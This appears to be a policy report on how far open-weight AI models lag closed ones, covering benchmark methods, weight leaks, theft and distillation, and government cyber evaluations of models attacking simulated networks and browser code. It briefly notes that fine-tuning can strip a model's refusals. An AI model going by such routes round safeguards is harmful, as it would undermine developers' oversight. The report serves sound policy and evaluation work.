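# Does withholding AI model weights buy time? Evidence from open-weight lag, leaks and distillation

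## What weights are and what it means to buy time by withholding them

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Whoever holds the file can run and modify the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its data and code are public. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. A hosting site can take down an open-weight model, which stops many casual users, but as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, nobody can recall the copies that others have already stored or posted elsewhere.

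The developer's control ends at the same moment. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can filter requests, cut off an abusive customer and correct a fault for every user at once. Someone who has the weights can train the model a little further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Licence terms are a weak substitute for the developer's control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, a use that Meta's licence forbade.

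Many developers keep the weights of their strongest models private, for both commercial and safety reasons. Some who make the safety argument want to keep dangerous capabilities from ever reaching the public, while others only want to give society time to prepare. Anthropic sought time to prepare in April 2026, when it held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong abilities in finding security holes in software. Through *Project Glasswing*, it gave a restricted group of partners, including Apple, Cisco and Amazon Web Services, early access so that they could repair their software. The company called this "a head start" for defenders. It expected the advantage to be temporary, forecasting that such capabilities would spread before long (quoted in Willison, 2026).

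### Controlling materials or controlling models

How much a head start is worth depends on what people can do with the model, and people disagree about that most sharply over biological weapons. Besides a model's instructions, an attacker who wants to use a pathogen needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill that is hard to learn from written advice. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, would put the controls on those other requirements. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation was enormously expensive, they write, but governments could more or less enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get around. AI has no such bottleneck. The core techniques are common knowledge, and open-weight models and paid access leave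 the public at most a few months behind the frontier, the highest capability that any publicly known model has reached. A government that still tried to prevent proliferation would have to license releases, restrict open weights and keep tightening the rules, and a single breakthrough that made training cheap could undo the effort.

The physical measure that comes up most often is screening synthetic DNA. Under screening, companies that make DNA to order compare each order with sequences of concern and check that the customer is legitimate before shipping it. Kapoor and Narayanan like such measures because they work the same way whichever model the attacker used, if any. *AI safety is not a model property*, published by AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, before the current models, recommended putting defences mainly downstream, where attackers use a model's output.

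Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that restrictions on models become less effective over time. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of capability falls fast once somebody has reached it. A rule meant to contain models that can help engineer smallpox therefore has to cover more people each year, until it reaches owners of ordinary gaming hardware. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-3, an early case. Training it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 about 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 took.

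Toner still sees value in delay. She calls the interval between frontier models and their widely available equals an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In biology, preparing could mean tighter DNA screening, stockpiles of protective equipment and better detection of outbreaks. She supports withholding new capabilities temporarily but opposes trying to withhold them permanently. She adds that spotting dangers earlier would also lengthen the buffer. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) defines the relevant interval more exactly, as the time between a laboratory telling governments about a capability and malicious actors getting hold of it. If a company uses a dangerous model internally for six months and tells nobody, those months are wasted as preparation time.

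Hardly anyone in this debate opposes the physical controls. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped to organise. Kapoor also signed it, as did the head of policy at EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models. The two camps disagree over whether restricting models adds anything useful while those controls are still weak, and the answer depends largely on how quickly anyone can strengthen them.

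Screening of DNA orders has developed slowly. Manufacturers formed a consortium for voluntary screening in 2009, and seventeen years later the signatories were still asking Congress to make it compulsory. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees real political momentum in the United States but counts congressional gridlock among the obstacles. A new federal policy covers publicly funded science, and according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it is up to Congress, which already has a bill to work from, to close the gap for all other buyers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent of those suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic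 tests. A few months of delay is too short for a programme of that length, but it could allow time to finish the last stage or pass the existing bill. Delay is better suited to software security, since a company with early access to a model can find and patch a vulnerability within a few months.

Physical controls also have gaps. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, notes that some suppliers have shipped fragments of dangerous pathogens with very little scrutiny, and that laboratories can now make DNA themselves on benchtop machines. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that mostly favours physical chokepoints, raises a more basic limit. Chokepoints work when the dangerous step is slow and needs inputs that somebody can see. A cyberattack needs no physical shipment, so the case for controlling materials rather than models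 carries over poorly to cyber, where the equivalent defence is finding and fixing weak systems. The post treats open-weight release as the strongest objection to its own position, because if a model gives real help towards a catastrophe, the weights can no longer be recalled by the time there is evidence of misuse. It therefore proposes a stricter threshold for publishing weights than for selling access.

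### Lag and marginal delay

Both sides talk about "a few months", a phrase that covers more than one quantity. The lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a capability level after a closed model reaches it. The score gap is the difference in benchmark score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months and the average score gap at 8 points on its own index for the first five months of 2026. Its *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

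An open-weight model's lag in months depends on both its score gap and how fast the best closed models are improving. If closed models gain two points a month, an open-weight model eight points behind is four months behind. If they gain four points a month, the same gap amounts to two months, which halves the time to prepare. People drafting a screening law or patching a hospital's computers therefore need to know the lag more than the score gap.

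Neither number measures what a particular developer achieved by holding back, so this report defines two more terms. Restraint is a developer's decision not to publish the weights of a model it could publish, whatever its motive, since a firm guarding its revenue delays open access as much as one worried about pathogens. Marginal delay is how much longer a capability takes to become openly available because of one developer's restraint.

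Suppose developer A reaches some capability level in January and keeps the weights private, and developer B publishes the weights of an equally capable model in June. If A had published immediately, anyone could have had the capability from January, so withholding the weights bought five months. If a developer C had published an equally capable model in February, the same decision by A would have bought one month.

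In both versions the lag happens to equal A's marginal delay, but when more than one developer withholds, it may not equal the marginal delay of each. Suppose C reaches the level in February and keeps its weights private, while B publishes in June as in the first version. The lag is still five months, from January to June. A's withholding added five months of delay, and C's added four, since C could have published in February. These marginal delays add up to nine months, more than the lag itself, because each compares what happened with a different alternative, one where A alone published and one where C alone did. The lag is the joint result of every developer's restraint, and a single developer's part in it depends on what the others do.

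A four-month lag is therefore relevant to a government that could bind every leading developer at once. A company deciding about its own model needs to know the marginal delay, meaning the time its own decision adds. If release dates are fixed, that delay is at most the lag and may be zero. But the dates are not entirely fixed. Other developers could have studied and built on A's weights, so withholding them may also delay later capability levels.

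Whether another model is "equal" depends on the use. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) calls a model that is good enough for a particular use an "adequate substitute", and points out that a model may be adequate for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out a whole intrusion unaided. B's model in June might end the wait for the first use and leave the second out of reach until autumn. The wait also depends on who is waiting. A state agency may have ways to get the capability in March, while the volunteers who maintain free software wait until June. Withholding would then have delayed defenders longer than the attackers it was aimed at. Commey does not think this settles the case for release, because publication cannot be undone and also gives the capability to opportunists who had no other way to get it.

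### How a withheld capability gets out

A capability usually becomes public through independent development, when another developer trains an equally strong model and publishes it, as B did in the hypothetical case. This can happen even if A's weights stay secret. Because training costs are falling, someone will eventually do this for any fixed level of capability.

Weights can also escape through a leak or a theft. Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers on request in 2023, and Bernardi and colleagues note that it was online for everyone a week later. A thief, unlike a leaker, has good reason to keep quiet, so a government that stole a model would end the delay for itself without changing the measured lag. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But they judge that current security may not stop the most capable attackers,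 and that some remedies, such as securing hardware supply chains, would probably take years.

The remaining route is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It doesn't require the weights, and a developer that sells access to a closed model supplies the outputs needed. Keeping a model entirely in-house closes this route but also denies the model to outside defenders. Project Glasswing takes a middle course, giving access to a short list of partners but not to the public.

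Commey treats routes like these as running in parallel, so the first to succeed determines the date. A developer with excellent security gains little time if a rival is due to publish next month.

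## How far open-weight models trail on benchmarks

Most published estimates of the lag come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models and score in the same way. To convert scores into months, a researcher has to choose the tests, combine the results into one number and decide when an open-weight model counts as having caught up. Estimates for the same model can range from two to eight months depending on those choices.

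### How Epoch AI builds its index

A single benchmark works poorly for comparing models over several years, because strong models eventually get nearly everything on it right and it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. When several models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, Epoch AI can work out how much harder the new one is, and it uses these links to put all the benchmarks on one scale.

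The statistics come from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. From the pattern of results alone, it estimates how able each student is and how hard each exam is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it with models in place of students and benchmarks in place of exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula is

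expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50 per cent. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch's example compares WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning coding tasks, with ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own level sharply but barely distinguishes between models far above or far below it.

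Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The units are arbitrary, so it sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch's *FAQ* offers a rough conversion from points to the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gap of eight points would mean a time horizon about three times as long.

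*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, describes how Epoch compares open and closed models using only each model's best score on each benchmark, whatever the settings and whichever company hosted the model. If one host runs an open-weight model badly, this doesn't lower the model's score as long as another host ran it well. Some scores come from developers, who can pick the flattering ones. Epoch tries to offset this by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, and it leaves out any model with too few scores. The research paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), received funding from Google DeepMind, one of the developers Epoch ranks, though Epoch holds all rights to the index.

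### From index points to months

With every model on one scale, Epoch AI subtracted the best open-weight score from the best overall score for each day and averaged the gaps. To measure the lag, it identified the open-weight model with the highest score so far on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, then found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open-weight model. The lag is the number of days between the two dates.

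The phrase "not significantly better" matters here because the scores are uncertain. Epoch scores Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published on April 20, 2026, at 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 18, 2025, at 153.5. Going by those scores alone, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro and was at least five months behind when it came out. But Kimi's plausible range is 148 to 159 and Gemini's is 151 to 161, so Kimi K2.6 might be the better model.

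Epoch handles the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws scores at random from its whole collection, with replacement, so some scores turn up more than once and others drop out. It then refits the index on that sample and repeats the process many times. It compares the open-weight model with the older closed one within each round, because a draw with many easy tests may push both scores the same way. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of rounds, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up, so Kimi K2.6 would need to beat Gemini 3 Pro in only one round out of twenty.

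Epoch used this rule to calculate its four-month average lag for early 2026. The corresponding score gap is eight points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the closed model, the lag rose to six months.

The 5 per cent rule can understate delay. The less data Epoch has on its models, the more the rounds scatter, and the easier it is for an open-weight model to win one round in twenty against a stronger rival, which shortens the measured lag. The pace of the frontier offers a rough check. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. At that pace, eight points amount to nearly seven months, which is closer to the strict figure. The strict figure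 also suits the question of delay better, since a model that is "not clearly worse" may still be somewhat worse.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, gave a headline lag of three months. It used a slightly different method, measuring the time between the first closed model to reach each score level and the first open-weight model to do so, again ignoring differences too small to be significant. DeepSeek-V2 therefore counted as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot within the period and disappeared for a few weeks in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini. Epoch describes its later figure of four months as slightly larger, but the two estimates are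 hard to tell apart given the change of method and the wide interval.

Epoch's latest average is still the one from May. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the score gap at five ECI points on September 1, 2026, or a little over four months at 14 points a year. That figure is for a single day after a summer of strong open releases, so it does not show that the average has fallen. Mozilla also estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's task lengths. The longest tasks that closed models could handle were then about 1.7 times as long as those open-weight models could handle. This is well below the threefold difference that Epoch's rough conversion gives for eight points, and that conversion may be out of date.

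Epoch thinks its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low. Leading companies do not release all of their best models, so its index may understate the frontier. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on non-public benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, than on public ones. The US government's evaluator has examined this second problem.

### CAISI's estimates

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and tests both American and Chinese models. It also uses item response theory, in a simpler form. Each model i has a capability θᵢ, each individual task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

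pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI's model has no slope parameter, so it assumes that every task is equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. CAISI also uses results on individual tasks, while Epoch uses results on whole benchmarks. When fitting the model, CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain, so a large set of mathematics questions cannot outweigh a small set of programming tasks.

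CAISI reports capability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means about fourteen times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76 per cent.

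To convert the score gap into months, CAISI looked for the American model most similar in capability to DeepSeek V4 Pro. This was GPT-5, released in August 2025, which makes the lag about eight months. CAISI compares countries rather than types of release, but its figure can also be used for open-weight models because DeepSeek V4 Pro was both open-weight and the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

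Two months later, on June 16, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it overall as level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag six months. In cyber alone, CAISI found that it matched a newer model, from February. Z.ai had described its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both from that spring. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it trailed on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and has not made public. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions,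 GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91.

### Public and non-public tests

One group of researchers measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on nine public and eight non-public benchmarks. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between when the first closed model crossed each one and when the first open-weight model did. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each. Based on about 110 such measurements, the lag in 2026 was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on non-public ones.

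This is probably partly because developers of open-weight models train towards the tests. Questions from a public benchmark, or close copies of them, can get into the training data by accident. A developer can also tune a model to do well on a known test without copying any questions. Closed developers have the same temptation, but the largest can see where their models fail on real work from how paying business customers use them, and they can probably draw on more varied data. If this is right, the lag could be longer on real tasks than on even the non-public tests, because people who write benchmarks of any kind and people who train models both favour tasks with answers that are easy to check.

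Other factors could make the lag measured on non-public benchmarks too long. The questions are often not fully secret. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's servers, and OpenAI had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the eight non-public sets. Any advantage from this access goes to closed models, which then cross thresholds earlier than their ability warrants. Luck also favors closed models, because the first model past a threshold is often one that had a good run, and evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones.

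Hosting problems may also lengthen the measured lag, mostly on non-public tests. Evaluators with secret questions don't want to send them to DeepSeek or Moonshot, so they often run the Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the data. These companies sometimes introduce small faults, which evaluators may never notice if scores drop only slightly.

To avoid relying on other companies' hosting, CAISI downloaded the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own cloud servers. To catch mistakes, it repeated tests for which the developers had published results and got matching scores. DeepSeek's model still came out eight months behind, so bad hosting cannot be the main cause of the lag, at least for that model. Scores can be sensitive to set-up, however. CAISI noted that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without a particular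 prompt that Z.ai recommends.

Non-public tests are better evidence than public ones of what withholding achieves, because people who want to misuse a model, or defend against one, have tasks that no developer specifically trained for. A fair estimate is that an open-weight model can match a closed one in four to six months on familiar kinds of problem. On unfamiliar work, the lag is more likely to be nearer eight months, with some allowance for the biases that favour closed models.

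### Looking backward and looking forward

All of these figures measure the lag backward, as the time since a closed model first performed as well as today's best open-weight model. A developer deciding whether to publish its newest model wants to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long it will take for an open-weight model to perform as well as that one. Nobody can observe this lag until such a model appears.

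The backward and forward lags are equal only while the lag holds steady. The backward figure overstates the wait ahead if open-weight developers are catching up faster each year, and understates it if they are falling behind. Estimating the forward lag from recent closed models would leave out those that open models have not yet matched, which are likely to include the longest waits. For this reason, the comparison of 17 benchmarks dates each gap by the release of the open-weight model that closed it, which makes its estimates for different years comparable.

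The backward lag also changes from day to day, even when nobody releases a model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) shows this with figures up to December 3, 2026. Raschka, who writes books on how language models work, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps one scale over several years. For each major open-weight model, he looked back from the day its weights became public to the first closed model on general sale that scored at least as high.

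Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, matching the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 no better open-weight model had come out, so the lag was 93 days. The lag grows by one day each day until the next strong open release, when it drops again. A lag measured on release day is therefore lower than an average over all days, such as Epoch's.

Raschka's other release-day lags range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 175 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, released on December 1, 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. The DeepSeek-R1 lag matches the 4.3 months that the threshold method gave using different tests. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its forward-looking lag was still growing.

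### Whether the lag is shrinking

Evan Cloutier, Max Kan and two colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, think open-weight models are catching up with closed ones much faster than before (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). They argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history, because developers learn to beat each test and everyone then loses interest in it. They divide the history into eras of early scaling, reasoning models and, at present, agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer. For each era they averaged scores on tests that people cared about at the time, and timed how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model.

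In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the lag roughly halves with each era, which would make it around 17 months in the first era.

The series covers only three eras, and the result depends heavily on what counts as catching up. The original DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored 12 points below o1-preview on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, so they dated the match to May. By Raschka's count and by the threshold method, the January model had already matched o1-preview, after 4.3 months. If so, the lag did not shorten in the agent era, when it was 4.8 to six months. Cloutier's measure is also narrower than the lag behind the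 frontier, because OpenAI and Google were already selling stronger models by the time DeepSeek's updated model matched o1-preview. Closed companies have also sped up. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a leading model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with about every 120 days in the reasoning era.

Other trend lines give mixed results. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a programmer who goes by yaroslavvb (2026) charts the 23 open-weight models that each beat every earlier open model on Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. But the 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two DeepSeek models came out less than a month apart, yet a trend line that starts at V3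 will show the lag falling, while one that starts at R1 is much less likely to.

In mid-2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a half-joking post by the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the lags on the Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero on that date. Raschka measured the lag on the same day, using a sister index from the Intelligence Index's publisher, and found it was 93 days.

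Since early 2025, open-weight models have usually trailed by two to six months on public tests, and the gap has not followed a trend steady enough to project forward.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months behind or eight

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed closed models range from about two to eight months, depending on the tests used. DeepSeek published the model on April 24, 2026. According to the company's own test results, released the same day, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb finds that it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, released 2.2 months earlier. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Epoch's index had no score for the model at the end of May.

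CAISI's detailed results show where the eight months come from. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No, but some outsiders may have seen them | 46 | 63 | 79 |
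| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad-style science) | Yes | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 on the mathematics tests and level with it or close to it on the science tests. Those results alone would support DeepSeek's claim that the model was about two months behind. The big differences are on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges, which DeepSeek's report did not include. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to show, while CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results.

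Every strong model scores 90 per cent or above on GPQA and the mathematics sets, so these tests cannot show much difference between models even where one exists. A two-month lag measured on them may only mean that the tests are too easy, not that anyone cheated. Familiarity with public tests probably explains some of the remaining variation in the lag. On software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 16 on PortBench, which is not. Familiarity can't explain the model's poor score on the hacking challenges, which CAISI estimated from part of the set, because those challenges are public too. The model also seems to be weak at long tasks with many steps, whether or not the tests are public.

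The Intelligence Index falls between these cases. It includes hard tests, but many are public, such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of questions from specialists. Its average also obscures some of the gap between open-weight and closed models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the three best open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, scored 34 to 36 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, against 44 per cent for GPT-5.5.

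The three figures are all correct, but they measure different things. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind on work that resembles well-known public tests, and about eight months behind on an evenly weighted mix that included long and unfamiliar tasks. The closed companies' secrecy therefore delayed someone who needs help with a textbook chemistry problem by at most two months, and someone who needs an agent to rebuild an unfamiliar program by closer to eight.

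### Time before release and time to reach a home computer

The lag between release dates leaves out two periods, both of which make the actual wait for a capability longer. The first is the time before a closed model's release, when only its developer can use it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models. Cloutier and colleagues give two examples. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, about 114 days before the public release of Claude Fable 5.

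Those days can be added to the measured lag. Amazon Ergo matched Claude Fable 5's score 175 days after the public could first use that model, and 289 days, or more than nine months, after mid-February. Open-weight developers also hold finished models before publishing them, so part of the added time is ordinary testing time. For about two of those months, the partners in Project Glasswing could prepare using the earlier Mythos Preview, while everyone outside the programme learned what such a model could do largely from what Anthropic chose to publish.

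The other delay comes after the open-weight release and affects people with ordinary equipment, because the leading open-weight models are very large. According to Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, although it uses only 49 billion of them at any one step. At one byte per weight, the file would take up about 1.6 terabytes, and a computer has to keep all of it in fast memory. A gaming graphics card holds a few dozen gigabytes at most. Anyone can download such a model, but running it at a useful speed requires a rack of specialised chips, either owned or rented by the hour.

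Smaller models take longer to catch up with the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. In Mozilla's figures from September 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the closed leader by three points on the Intelligence Index, while the best that would run on a single graphics processor trailed by 23. A criminal group or government agency that can pay for servers can use the larger models as soon as their weights are released, but a hobbyist with one gaming card may have to wait most of a year after a closed model's release for similar performance.

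## Lag in cyber and biological capabilities

General scores average mathematics, programming, science and other subjects, but people preparing to defend against misuse need to know about each ability separately, and above all when an open-weight model becomes good enough to make a particular harm feasible.

A model's lag in a dangerous ability can differ from its overall lag. GLM-5.2 was six months behind on CAISI's overall scale but only four months behind in cyber, so a security team that planned around the overall figure would have been two months late.

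AI companies' safety policies define the capability levels they consider dangerous. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's policy rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Withholding weights delays this kind of harm only while closed models are above the level and open-weight models are below it. If no model has reached the level, the lag isn't yet delaying that harm. If an open-weight model has already passed it, withholding a stronger model's weights can only delay more serious harm.

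Evaluators can't test the harm itself, so they use substitutes. In cyber, these can be fairly realistic, since a model can attack a complete simulated network. In biology, most tests assess only written answers.

### The UK institute's lag study

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used two kinds of test.

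One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does without its source code. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. It rates 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

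The other kind is the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. In a range called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 computers and has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI records the average number of steps it completes.

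On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI based its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag on these results. It had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

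The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits open-weight models in general. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on whole attacks was therefore more than seven months.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep track of a long task. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but CAISI's PortBench results are consistent with his view. For now, attackers wait less time for open-weight models that can help with single steps than for ones that can run a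 whole operation.

The four-month figure for narrow tasks looks fairly solid. When AISI repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, using different tests. AISI did little to tune the open-weight models for its tests, so it may have slightly underrated them. The narrowing since 2025 is less certain, because the earlier figure comes from internal evaluations and the two ranges overlap.

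In AISI's tests, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, the average cost was $12.50 for Opus and $0.28 for DeepSeek.

A low price partly makes up for a model's weakness, because an attacker can run the model many times. Wallace and colleagues point out that someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws can fail hundreds of times without consequence, but an intruder in a live system who keeps failing is likely to be noticed.

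### Kimi K3 and full control of a machine

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on its own service on July 16, 2026, and promised to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together between those dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University.

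ExploitBench uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program up to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker take over the target.

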